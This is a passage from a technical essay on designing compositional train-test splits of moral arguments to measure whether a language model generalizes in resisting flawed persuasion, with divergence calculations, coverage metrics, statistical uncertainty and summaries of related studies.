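The argument about the son could be paired with the flawed argument that parents shouldn't choose a six-year-old's bedtime any more than they should choose his future wife. Both are analogies about autonomy, but this one fails because a six-year-old can't yet judge how much sleep he needs.

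The equal numbers in step 2 stop a model from doing well by rejecting every argument with a particular scheme. Keysers and colleagues took the same precaution with CFQ's yes-or-no questions. Their program chose at random between a version with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so that a question's form wouldn't reveal its answer.

With equal numbers, the stubborn and compliant models from the previous section would both score 50%, so a score of 60% on the withheld cells would be close to failure.

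### Calculating the divergences

Each of the twelve components makes up one twelfth of all component labels, both in the training set and among the withheld arguments. The formula for atom divergence, which an earlier section derived, gives

$$\mathcal{D}_A = 1 - 12\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^{0.5}\left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^{0.5} = 0.$$

For compound divergence, the items are the 36 cells. Each seen cell has a share of 1/30 in training and 0 among the withheld arguments, and each withheld cell has shares of 0 and 1/6. Every product in the sum is therefore zero, and $\mathcal{D}_C = 1$. CFQ's hardest splits reached only about 0.7, but that figure covers many overlapping groups of rules, while the table has only one kind of pair, so the higher divergence doesn't make the moral split harder.

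The result changes if the developer pools familiar and withheld arguments into one test set. Suppose that half of the test set consists of the 300 withheld arguments and the other half of 300 fresh arguments from the seen cells, ten from each. A seen cell then has a share of 1/60 in the test set, and

$$\mathcal{D}_C = 1 - 30\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{30}\right)^{0.1}\left(\tfrac{1}{60}\right)^{0.9} = 1 - 0.5^{0.9} \approx 0.46.$$

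This value holds only if the fresh arguments come evenly from all 30 seen cells. If they came from just six of them, the divergence would be 0.54. Pooling also hides differences in performance, since a model that handles 90% of the arguments from seen cells and 60% of the withheld ones would score 75%. It's better to report a score and a divergence for each set separately.

### Counting new combinations

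A developer who tracks topics as well as schemes and considerations has three kinds of pair to count. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for comparing datasets in this way, now called *set-difference combinatorial coverage*. It is the share of the combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. For a test set $T$ and a training set $S$,

$$\text{SDCC}^t(T,S) = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|},$$

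where $T^t$ is the set of all combinations of $t$ components that occur in the test set, and $S^t$ is the same for the training set. A value of 0 means that training contains every combination in the test set, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

For pairs of scheme and consideration, the value for the withheld arguments is 6/6, or 1. It looks very different once the five topics count as components too, because the training set contains every topic with every scheme and with every consideration:

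| Kind of pair | Pairs among the withheld arguments | Missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme and consideration | 6 | 6 |
| Scheme and topic | 30 | 0 |
| Consideration and topic | 30 | 0 |
| All pairs | 66 | 6 (9%) |

The arguments are the same as before, but coverage has dropped from 100% to 9%, and compound divergence over all three kinds of pair has dropped from 1 to 0.33.

Counting triples instead doesn't solve the problem. All 30 triples of scheme, consideration and topic among the withheld arguments are new, so the value returns to 100%, but an easier split could have the same value. For example, a developer could withhold analogies about autonomy at work while training the model on analogies about autonomy in the other four topics. Developers therefore have to report which pairings they withheld, because no single percentage shows this.

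In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the measure on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Each image had four labelled features, including the digit and the average brightness. An image counted as uncovered if at least one pair of its features never appeared together in training. At a 45-degree rotation, the network recognized 49% of the covered images and 18% of the uncovered ones.

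The overall share of test pairs missing from training was less informative. It stayed between 5 and 10% at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90 degrees. In another comparison, two training sets had similar values on this measure, 0.078 and 0.070, but one left 1,337 of the 30,000 test images uncovered and the other only 232. This can happen because the measure counts each combination once, no matter how many examples contain it. The moral split has the opposite mismatch, since only 9% of the pairs are new but every withheld argument contains one of them.

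In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) examined six other datasets and found that how well coverage metrics anticipate errors depends heavily on the dataset. Coverage is therefore useful for describing what a split withholds, but the split's difficulty can only be determined by testing.

### How new the withheld cells are

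A combination withheld from training may still require nothing new from the model if training included an equivalent one. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small networks that apply a sequence of operations to a string of letters. Some sequences are equivalent. For example, sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking it first and then sorting. Networks trained only on final results scored 4% on withheld sequences when training included no equivalents of them, and 70% when it included an equivalent for every one. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new.

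Two kinds of equivalence could occur in the moral table. One comes from the overlap between fairness and desert. In run 6 the developer withholds analogies about desert, but the model still trains on analogies about fairness, and the same reply may often fit both. The developer can test for this with an extra run that withholds both cells. If the model scores much lower on analogies about desert than in run 6, it had probably been relying on the fairness analogies.

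The other kind is harder to notice. If every flawed analogy fails because the two cases differ, a model can judge all analogies by comparing cases, without thinking about autonomy. Comparing cases is a useful general skill, but it would let a model pass the test without combining anything. Some flaws in each cell should therefore concern the consideration instead. Suppose the adult son has asked his parents to pick a career for him. Choosing his career is still like choosing his wife, but the parents wouldn't be overriding his wishes, so the appeal to autonomy fails.

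A test argument's novelty also depends on how much it shares with the nearest training example. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and varied how many labelled features a test image could share with its closest training image. None of the models generalized properly when test images could have entirely new feature values, and nearly all were perfect when the whole combination was familiar. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared features.

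An analogy about autonomy in medicine shares two of its three labels with some training examples, such as an analogy about harm in medicine. The developer could make the test harder by also withholding every argument that shares two labels with it, including all analogies in medicine and all arguments about autonomy in medicine, so that the nearest training example shares only one label.

Training on 30 of 36 cells, or 83%, may also make the test too easy. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) withheld 20% of all possible objects and trained image models on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. On one of its three datasets, the models handled new objects as well as familiar ones, so the researchers cut the training shares to 10%, 5% and 1%.

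The developer can run a similar check on the moral split by keeping the same six withheld cells for testing but training on fewer of the others. With 1,200 training arguments in total, the model could train on 40 from each of 30 cells, or on 100 from each of 12 cells chosen so that every row and column contains two.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with image generators in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* Generators trained on many combinations of features, with few images of each, did better than generators trained on few combinations with many images of each. If the same is true of arguments, a developer who wants a robust model should fill more cells before adding more arguments to each. A good score at 30 cells and a poor one at 12 would mean the model's success depends on broad coverage.

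### Four test sets

A low score on withheld combinations could have several causes, so the developer needs other test sets for comparison. Each of the four sets below adds a different kind of novelty:

| Test set | Example in run 1 | What is new | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | A fresh precedent about loyalty | The text and the details of the case | The model learned the training texts, not how to answer that kind of argument |
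| Withheld combinations | An analogy about autonomy | The pairing of scheme and consideration | The model can't combine familiar components |
| Withheld component | An argument from expert opinion about harm | The scheme | The model can't handle an unfamiliar kind of inference |
| Longer chains | A slippery slope about fairness with an analogy as one step | The structure | The model can't follow an argument with several parts |

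*Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) used the first three kinds of novelty in a set of 64,331 questions about the Freebase database. A quarter of the test questions were of familiar kinds, a quarter combined familiar components in new ways, and half came from subject areas missing from training. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how much a system's answers overlap with the correct ones. BERT is a pretrained language model, and the systems without it represented words in an older way.

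| System | Familiar kinds | New combinations | Unseen components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a database query, with BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Writes a database query, without BERT | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Ranks candidate queries, with BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Ranks candidate queries, without BERT | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |

BERT made almost no difference on familiar questions but a large difference on the other test sets, especially the one with unseen components. The best system did slightly better on unseen components than on new combinations, so the test sets don't follow a simple order of difficulty. The questions from the unseen subject areas may have been easier in other ways.

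#### New wording

The reserved arguments from seen cells show how well the model does when only the text is new. Gu and colleagues also grouped different phrasings of the same question and scored each group in two ways. The first counted a group as correct if the system got any phrasing right, and the second only if it got all of them right. A developer can do the same with three rewrites of each moral argument. If a model handles at least one rewrite of 90% of the arguments but all three rewrites of only 60%, its replies depend heavily on the wording.

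#### A withheld component

To test an unfamiliar scheme, the developer can add a seventh and leave it out of every training run. One option is argument from expert opinion, such as a vet's warning that a long car journey would harm an old dog. The developer could instead delete one of the six existing rows, but that would need a separate training run.

Research on how cells respond to changes in two genes uses the same distinction. One set of splits in *PerturbCellRL* (2026) withholds 37 gene pairs at a time but keeps each individual gene in training, while another set also withholds the individual genes. *COVR* (2021), a set of questions about photographs, likewise has separate tests for new pairings of two properties and for properties missing from training.

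*A Description-Derived Drug-Drug Interaction Benchmark Reveals Split-Dependent Molecular Representation Rankings* (2026) reports the overlap between training and test data for both drug pairs and individual drugs. In its random split, no pair occurs in both training and test, but 4,169 of the 4,207 test drugs also occur in training. For moral arguments, a developer could report the same two figures for cells and components.

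#### Longer chains

Suppose a school lets a pupil resit a test because he was ill. Someone objects that the school must then let another pupil resit because her dog was ill, since the cases are alike. Soon, the objector says, anyone with an excuse will get a second chance, which is unfair to those who prepared. This argument is a slippery slope whose first step is an analogy. In run 1, the model has already trained on each of these two schemes paired with an appeal to fairness, so only the structure is new.

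If the chain included a withheld pair, a failure could be due to the pair or to the structure. The results of Pruthi and colleagues are a good reason to test the two separately. Networks trained to write out every intermediate result were almost perfect on withheld sequences of the length used in training, but did well on other lengths only if they were close to that one. This was partly because the operations occurred in different positions than in training. The same could happen with arguments if training contains some short chains and the analogy always comes first in them.

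Chains are also longer than single-scheme arguments. As a control, the developer can pad some single-scheme arguments to the same length with harmless background about the school and the pupils. If the model does well on these but badly on the chains, length alone isn't the problem.

### Faults that could distort the result

Some cells may not yield enough natural arguments. The most likely is the one that combines exceptional case with fairness, because fairness means treating similar cases alike, while an exceptional-case argument depends on this case being different. Writers can still combine the two, for instance by arguing that a student with dyslexia needs extra time to have the same chance as everyone else, but they may soon run out of ideas. Gu and colleagues asked graduate students whether a real person might plausibly ask each computer-generated question, and the students approved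 86.5%. A developer should calculate the approval rate for each cell, because a cell where reviewers reject most arguments may contain only odd ones.

If a cell has to stay empty, the remaining 35 can no longer form six balanced sets. In the run that would have withheld the empty cell, the test set has only five cells, and none of its arguments use that cell's scheme or appeal to its consideration. Atom divergence rises from 0 to 0.087, more than four times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set. The developer can choose a different set of six cells for that run, but then at least one other cell is not withheld in any of the six runs, so covering all 35 takes a seventh.

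Software testers face a similar problem when they try to cover every pair of settings with as few tests as possible. For ten on-off switches, six tests are enough, although there are 1,024 possible combinations. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the smallest set of tests goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are impossible, meaning no known method is fast in every case. The table is small enough to solve by hand, but a design with many components and impossible pairs would need software.

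Arguments in different cells can also differ in length and strength. Slippery slopes tend to be longer than analogies, and writers may find stronger arguments about harm than about loyalty. Even in CFQ's carefully built splits, training questions were on average 4 to 13% shorter than test questions. The developer can set the same length range for every cell and ask people who don't know the purpose of the split to rate how convincing each argument is. If the ratings for sound arguments differ much between cells, writers should replace some of those arguments.

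A text generator can leave recognizable traces too. If one language model writes all the sound arguments and another adds the flaws, the model under test could learn to recognize the second writer. Each writer, whether a person or a program, should therefore produce both sound and flawed arguments for every cell. To check for remaining traces, the developer can train a classifier to tell sound from flawed arguments using only word counts and punctuation. If it does clearly better than chance on arguments it wasn't trained on, superficial features of the text reveal which arguments are flawed. Having many people paraphrase the arguments also helps. Gu and colleagues employed 6,685 crowd workers, most of them for paraphrasing and checking, and discarded 17.4% of the paraphrases as unfaithful or unnatural.

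Wrong labels can let withheld combinations into training, so they are probably more dangerous than they seem. Suppose 5% of the 3,000 training arguments have one component mislabeled at random. Each of these 150 arguments really belongs to one of the ten other cells in the same row or column, two of which are withheld. About 30 training arguments, or 1%, would then belong to withheld cells. As in the earlier two-by-two example, a 1% leak is enough to reduce compound divergence from 1 to 0.37.

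A 5% error rate is plausible. Gu and colleagues checked 100 of their questions and the associated paraphrases, and estimated an overall error rate of 5.6%, even with trained annotators and clearly defined components. For moral arguments, two people who don't know the intended cell should each label every training argument, and the developer should discard any argument that either of them places in a withheld cell. The developer should also discard any argument that appeals to two considerations, since it belongs to two cells.

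The last fault arises after the split is finished, when developers choose training settings such as the number of passes through the data. They usually try several settings and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. If that set contains arguments from withheld cells, they are choosing settings that suit those cells. Keysers and colleagues recommend tuning on a random split or on part of the training set instead. Developers may lose little by doing this. Camposampiero and colleagues tried selection methods designed to favour new combinations, and these did no better than ordinary validation on familiar ones. In the moral split, ten training arguments from each seen cell could serve as the validation set. The developer should create a new validation set for each run, because the withheld cells change between runs.

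### How certain the result is

The 300 withheld arguments come from only six cells, and some cells may be much harder for the model than others. If the arguments were all independent, a score of 60% would have a standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) of about 3 points. With only six cells, it could be larger.

Suppose the model's true scores average 60% and vary between cells with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15 points. With $n$ arguments in each of six cells, the standard error is

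$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + v/n}{6}},$$

where $v$ is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong result within a cell, here about 0.22. More arguments reduce only the second term.

| Arguments per cell | Total | Standard error if all arguments were independent | Standard error with varying cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 6.3 points | 8.6 points |
| 50 | 300 | 2.8 points | 6.7 points |
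| 100 | 600 | 2.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 points | 6.2 points |

Adding more arguments cannot bring the standard error below $15/\sqrt{6}$, or about 6 points. With 50 arguments per cell, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 60% runs from roughly 43% to 77%. Two training methods could easily be equally good even if their scores on these cells differ by ten points.

This calculation treats the six cells as a random sample from many possible combinations. If the developer only wants the average over the 36 cells in the table, the uncertainty is smaller. Each set contains every scheme and every consideration once, so a scheme that is hard everywhere affects all the sets equally. The first set might still be easier than the rest, because its six pairings come from the examples in the inventory and may be among the most natural ones.

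The remedy is to rotate the withheld cells. The developer returns to the same copy of the model, from before any training on these arguments, and repeats the run with the cells marked 2 withheld, then does the same for those marked 3, and so on. After six runs, every cell has been withheld once. With 36 cells instead of six, the standard error due to differences between cells falls from about 6 points to $15/\sqrt{36} = 2.5$. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because cells in the same row share a scheme and the six withheld cells in a run share a trained model.

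Rotation also keeps a cell's general difficulty from adding to the generalization gap. In a single run, the seen and withheld scores come from different cells, so the gap may only mean that the withheld cells are harder. Over six runs, the developer tests the model on the same 50 reserved arguments about, say, loyalty and precedent five times after training on that cell and once after training without it. The developer subtracts each cell's withheld score from the average of its other five scores, then averages the 36 differences.

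Results also vary between training runs. Sethi and colleagues trained the same image generator ten times on arrows at angles between 45 and 315 degrees, changing only the random starting point, and then asked for angles outside that range. Four of the ten were off by less than 2 degrees on average, three by 8 to 15 degrees, and three by more than 30 degrees for angles near 0. This tested extrapolation rather than new combinations, but Kim and Linzen also found standard deviations of 6 to 8 points between repeated runs on COGS.

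If repeated runs on moral arguments varied by 7 points, a single run on one withheld set would have a standard error of about 9 points, even with unlimited arguments. Six rotations with one run each would reduce it to about 4 points. Keysers and colleagues trained each network five times per experiment. Doing the same for six rotations would take 30 runs, which is practical for a small model trained on 3,000 arguments but not for a very large one. If the developer can do only six runs, rotating the withheld cells is better than repeating the first split six times, because it averages over variation between splits as well as between runs.

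Even after six rotations, each cell has only one withheld score, based on 50 arguments and one run, so the result for any single cell is weak evidence. Averages over a row or column are more reliable. If the gap is 40 points for slippery slopes and close to zero for the other schemes, the developer has a good idea of where the training data need work, whereas the overall average of about 7 points would look almost harmless.

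## What withheld combinations show that random test prompts hide

Withholding combinations takes far more work than shuffling the arguments and setting some aside for testing. It is worthwhile only if a random test would miss something, which depends on how often random test prompts contain combinations new to the model.

### How often a random test prompt is new

Suppose all 36 cells are equally likely, and a developer draws 200 training prompts and some test prompts at random. Whichever cell a test prompt belongs to, each training prompt has a 35/36 chance of belonging to a different one. The chance that training missed the test prompt's cell entirely is

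$$\left(\tfrac{35}{36}\right)^{200} \approx 0.0036,$$

or about 0.4%. Usually the test contains no unseen cell at all, because in about 88% of such draws the 200 training prompts already cover all 36 cells.

Real arguments aren't spread evenly over the cells. If cell $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of all prompts, the chance that a random test prompt comes from a cell missing from the 200 training prompts is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{200}$. A rare cell is more likely to be missing from training, but it also comes up less often in the test, so with 36 cells this chance can't exceed about 6.4%, however uneven the shares are.

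Random tests include some new combinations. With five topics, there are 180 triples of scheme, consideration and topic, and the chance that a test prompt's triple is new is $(179/180)^{200}$, or about 33%. But almost every pair in those triples is familiar, so a model with a stock reply for each pairing of scheme and consideration can usually reuse it. Random tests therefore rarely check how the model handles an unfamiliar pairing.

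*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) gives an example of such reuse in arithmetic. Shintani tested a simple program that only looks up single-digit sums from its training data, for example that 9 and 7 give 6 and carry 1. After training on a random 80% of all sums of two two-digit numbers, the program got every remaining sum right, because the training sums included every pair of digits many times. When the training sums left out some pairs of digits in the ones column, the program got none of the test sums right. A perfect score on a random split therefore required no more knowledge of addition than a table of digit pairs.

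### Two invented models

This comparison uses made-up figures. A "narrow" model has learned excellent replies to the combinations in its training set and little else. A "broad" model does slightly worse on those combinations but equally well on new ones.

| Model | Seen cells | Unseen cells | Random test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95% | 50% | 94.8% |
| Broad | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

The narrow model scores higher on the random test, but the broad model scores 40 points higher on the withheld cells. A developer who compared training methods by their random-test scores would choose the narrow model.

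If a share $u$ of the test prompts comes from unseen cells, the narrow model scores $95 - 45u$ percent, which is below the broad model's 90 only when $u$ exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Since $u$ averages at most 6.4% in a random test of this size, the narrow model would score higher on average however the arguments were distributed over the 36 cells.

After release, the narrow model will likewise give more good replies if fewer than one in nine of the users' arguments combine components in a way that training lacked. The random test predicts performance reasonably well for users whose arguments resemble the training set, but it provides little information about performance with users who argue differently.

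### Measured parallels

The closest real parallel comes from work on classifiers unrelated to persuasion. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports that several standard robustness benchmarks include every combination of their labelled attributes in both training and test data. In Waterbirds, for example, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs that show the bird against water or land. The researchers removed one combination from training, such as waterbirds on land, and left the test set unchanged. They repeated this for every combination and averaged the results.

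The table shows each network's accuracy on the combination where it was least accurate. Group DRO is a training method that focuses on the combinations with the most errors, and CRM is the researchers' own method.

| Benchmark | Training method | Worst combination, none withheld | Worst combination, one withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Ordinary | 68.0% | 7.5% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 57.0% | 34.3% |
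| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 87.3% | 42.3% |
| Waterbirds | CRM | 86.0% | 78.7% |

Withholding a combination reverses the ranking of the methods on both benchmarks, much as it does for the two invented models. On Waterbirds, the two methods score almost the same when training includes every combination, but differ by 36 points when one is missing. The size of the drop varies widely between benchmarks. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the score for ordinary training fell only from 61.0% to 55.9%. These benchmarks have few combinations (Waterbirds has four), so removing one takes away much more of the evidence than withholding six of 36 cells.

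A study of arguments themselves covers more data but is harder to interpret. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained four models, all BERT or close variants of it, to tell sentences that contain an argument from sentences that don't. They used 1,700 sentences from each of 17 collections, and tested each model on held-out sentences from the collection it was trained on and on the other 16 collections. They scored the models with macro F1, which averages the scores for the two kinds of sentence. Guessing would give about 0.5.

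The best models averaged 0.79 on sentences from the collection they were trained on. When Feger and colleagues tested models on a different collection, 97% of the scores were below that average and 62% were below 0.65, even counting only the best of the four models in each test. A random split within one collection had not revealed this drop.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers deleted function words, discourse markers such as "because", and punctuation. This removed about half of each sentence and left a list of topic words, such as "increase routes people transport easily". The best scores within each collection fell by only about 0.07 on average. The models had apparently learned which topics tend to go with arguments in a particular collection. The exception was a collection that defines arguments by five signals, including "so" and "if", where the best score fell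 from 0.96 to 0.59.

Some of the drop between collections occurs because they define "argument" differently. A model may correctly apply the definition it learned and still score low on another collection. Topic and type of text also change, so the study can't show that new combinations in particular caused the drop. The results somewhat support training on varied material. Models trained on 16 collections and tested on the remaining one averaged 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 across all tests of models trained on a single collection.

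Another study seems to show an even more dramatic collapse. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, trained classifiers to separate propaganda from ordinary news about the war in Ukraine. They compared a random split with splits that put different news sources, political leanings or levels of credibility in the training and test sets. A classifier that used only the text had the following results:

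| Split | Accuracy | F1 for propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.45% | 88.54 |
| Political leaning | 79.45% | 88.54 |
| News source | 20.54% | 0.0 |
| Credibility | 20.54% | 0.0 |

The two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%, which is suspicious. If about 79.5% of the test articles are propaganda, a classifier that labels every article propaganda has an accuracy of 79.5% and an F1 of about 88.5, while one that labels none of them propaganda has an accuracy of 20.5% and an F1 of zero. The text-only classifier almost certainly did one or the other every time, so it probably hadn't learned to recognize propaganda even where it scored well. The version that Faye and colleagues recommend also uses genre, topic and persuasion techniques. Its accuracy was 78 to 79% on three of the four splits, and it also never exceeded 79.45%.

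The study is therefore weak evidence that a working classifier fails on new sources. It is better evidence for the simpler precaution of comparing every score with what a constant answer would get. In the moral split, half the arguments in every cell are sound, so a constant answer would be right half the time.

### Choosing a split for a purpose

Hard splits can mislead too, so the hardest one available isn't always the best choice. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) compares random splits with adversarial ones, which deliberately make the training and test data differ. The task was to divide words into meaningful parts in 19 languages. With random splits, a small Transformer had an F1 of 0.68 on both the test data and new samples. With adversarial splits, it scored 0.59 on the test data but 0.67 on the new samples. The random splits therefore predicted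 performance on more data of the same kind better.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that random splits make models look too good, and that even maximally biased splits often underestimate the errors on new data. They recommend several independent test sets or, failing that, several biased splits. The two studies may disagree because the new data differed from the old more in one study than in the other. Neither random nor biased splits reliably predict errors on new data in every setting.

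*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation published between 1981 and 2024. It concludes that the choice between random and adversarial tests should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and that "there is no one right answer". It also examines the author checklists of two major research venues, ACL and NeurIPS. Both cover details of the training and test split, but neither specifically covers the choice between random and adversarial testing.

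To estimate how often users will get a good reply next month, a developer should test the model on a random sample of real conversations. That score can't show whether training taught the model to weigh arguments in general, because it would be high either way. A developer who makes that claim also needs to test on withheld combinations. Once the split exists, reporting both scores takes little extra work.

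### Reading the two scores

A score on seen cells and a score on withheld cells can each be high or low, which gives four patterns:

| Seen cells | Withheld cells | Likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can combine these components, or could already handle the combinations before this training | Test the same model before it trains on the arguments |
| High | Low | It learned replies to particular combinations | Score sound and flawed arguments separately |
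| Low | High | The withheld cells are easier, or the seen cells contain wrong labels | Rotate the withheld cells and relabel a sample |
| Low | Low | Training taught little, or the labels are unreliable | Test on the training arguments, and have people attempt the test |

The first and last rows can have the same generalization gap. A model that scores 90% on both sets has a gap of zero, and so does a model that scores 52% on both, so a developer should always report both scores along with the gap.

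Scores from before training also help with the second row. Suppose a model handled 70% of the arguments in every cell before training, and afterward handles 95% in seen cells and 50% in withheld ones. Training then taught the model a habit that makes it worse at arguments it used to handle, which goes beyond a failure to generalize.

A low score on withheld cells can come from yielding too easily or from resisting too much. Kim and Flanigan's results on moral questions, with notes that claimed strong support for one answer, show how different the two can be:

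| Model | Kept its answer under misleading pressure | Changed its answer under helpful pressure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 15.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

The averages differ by only four points, but GPT-4o mostly kept its answers and GPT-4o-mini mostly changed them. (As an earlier section explained, the benchmark's labels matched the models' initial answers only about half the time, so these figures describe how much the models moved better than how wisely.)

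Excessive resistance is a particular risk after training against persuasion, because a model may learn to accept only the kinds of sound arguments it trained on. In run 1 of the split, such a model would correctly reject the flawed analogy about a six-year-old's bedtime but also reject the sound one about an adult son's career. The remedy is to add sound arguments to its training, whereas a model that yields to flawed arguments should be trained on flawed ones from a wider range of cells.

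### When the new combination is a better argument

If a model changes its judgment more often in the withheld cells, the arguments there may be better, in which case changing its judgment is not a failure. This objection defeats any test that only counts changed verdicts. It is much weaker when people have judged whether each argument is sound, because the model then loses points only for yielding to a flawed argument or rejecting a sound one.

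Some labelling errors would still support the objection. Suppose a model has said that parents may choose their adult son's career, and a user replies that they should no more choose his career than his lottery numbers. The comparison is poor, since little depends on which numbers someone picks. But the user is also pointing out that the career is the son's own decision, which is a good reason to change the judgment. If the writer intended a flawed analogy and labelled the argument as one, the test would penalize the model for reasonably changing its judgment. Annotators should therefore judge whether the argument as a whole gives good reason to change, without knowing what the writer intended.

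Flawed arguments also differ in how convincing they are, so the developer should compare only those that people rated as similarly convincing when the split was built. If flawed arguments with similarly low ratings change the model's judgment 10% of the time in seen cells and 40% in withheld cells, a difference in strength probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Whether the cells match real conversations

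The table weights all 36 cells equally, but users make some kinds of argument more often than others. Suppose a model handles 90% of arguments from consequences well and 50% of all others. Its average over the cells is 57%. If 70% of users' arguments are about consequences, the model will handle 78% of all their arguments well, so the table underestimates its performance. With a different mix of arguments, the table could just as easily overestimate it.

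A developer can answer this part of the objection by labeling a sample of real conversations, finding the share $w_c$ of arguments that falls into each cell $c$, and calculating the weighted score $\sum_c w_c s_c$, where $s_c$ is the model's score in that cell. Equal weights are still useful for diagnosis because they show which pairings the model can't handle.

Reweighting doesn't help if real conversations differ from the test in other respects. In their study of everyday moral conflicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked for verdicts in three formats. In one, the model received only the post, without instructions or a list of possible verdicts, which is closest to how people ask for advice. Only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same in all three formats. Part of the disagreement comes from sorting free replies into categories, since two human annotators agreed on the category for only 66.1%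 of a sample. But even the two more structured formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

A model that passes a test with a fixed question format may behave differently in an ordinary chat. Withholding cells doesn't solve this problem, but a developer can put some of the same arguments into natural conversations and check whether the gap between seen and withheld cells persists. If it does, the main finding doesn't depend on the format, even if the individual scores do.

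### The worst cell

An average over cells is a poor guide to safety if someone is looking for the weakest cell. Suppose a model resists 92% of flawed arguments in each of 35 cells and 20% in the remaining one, for an average of 90%. In three independent attempts, someone who picks cells at random has a 27% chance of changing the model's judgment at least once, compared with 99% for someone who knows the weak cell and uses it each time.

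This kind of uneven vulnerability is realistic. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models are easier to persuade on some subjects than others. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, finds that moral verdicts about society flip most often under nearly every kind of pressure. Its explanation is that these verdicts depend on abstract norms such as justice or liberty, which leave more room for reinterpretation than concrete harm does. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate abstract norms as the cause.

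Averaging over runs can also hide a weak spot. Mahajan and colleagues withheld combinations from MultiNLI one at a time. Averaged over all these runs, CRM scored 58.7% and a competing method scored 55.0%. When they withheld the hardest combination, the scores were 31.0% and 19.7%.

The objection is right that developers should report the lowest cells along with the average, but the lowest measured score is partly bad luck. Each cell in the split has 25 flawed test arguments. Even if a model's true resistance rate were 90% in every cell, the lowest of the 36 scores would typically be about 76%. Developers should therefore retest the few lowest cells with new arguments and treat any that stay low as real weaknesses. A determined persuader can still search for the most effective wording within any cell, so developers also need a separate test in which people or programs actively try to change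 the model's judgment.

### What the split leaves untested

The most serious limitation is that the split can test only the components in its inventory. The six considerations don't include promises or gratitude, for instance, so no cell covers a user who argues, "You said I could tell my sister about the affair, but I promised her husband I wouldn't." A model could score 95% in every cell and still handle promises badly. The separate test with an unfamiliar scheme helps somewhat, but it covers only a scheme the developer thought to add.

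A missing component can also be something not usually considered part of the argument, such as the point of view. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas stayed the same after small edits to the text but changed when the point of view changed. A developer who varied only details such as the weather would have called these verdicts stable. Similarly, if every argument in the moral split is a polite message in the first person, the scores don't measure how the model responds to arguments that a user makes angrily, tells as a story about someone else or repeats over twenty messages. The effect of any of these changes could also depend on the cell. For example, a model might handle analogies about loyalty well until the user tells them from the friend's side.

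Developers can look for missing components by collecting real conversations in which the model changed its moral judgment and asking annotators to place each argument in the table. If a quarter of the arguments fit no cell, the split's scores don't apply to that quarter, but those arguments suggest which components to add. This search can still miss components, because it finds only arguments that users have already tried.

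## Whether a combination can be withheld from a pretrained model

A developer who builds the moral split decides what the model sees in post-training, but usually has no control over pretraining. Run 1 withholds analogies about autonomy, but pretraining text includes newspapers, novels, sermons, philosophy papers and advice forums. That text almost certainly contains the argument that parents who choose their son's career might as well choose his wife, and probably a reply to it.

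At full strength, the objection runs as follows:

1. Pretraining text contains arguments that pair every scheme in the table with every consideration, along with people's replies to them.
2. A model that meets a withheld combination in the test can therefore adapt a reply it has already read.
3. So a high score on the withheld cells doesn't show that the model can combine components for itself. It may only show recall.

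Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. They accept that the method was sound for networks trained only on a benchmark's own examples, but argue that it becomes less valid as pretraining collections grow. The divergence formula shows how much is at stake. Suppose that everything the model has read, pretraining included, is spread evenly over the 36 cells. The compound divergence between that material and the six withheld cells is

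$$\mathcal{D}_C = 1 - 6\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{36}\right)^{0.1}\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{0.9} \approx 0.16,$$

whereas it was 1 when only post-training counted.

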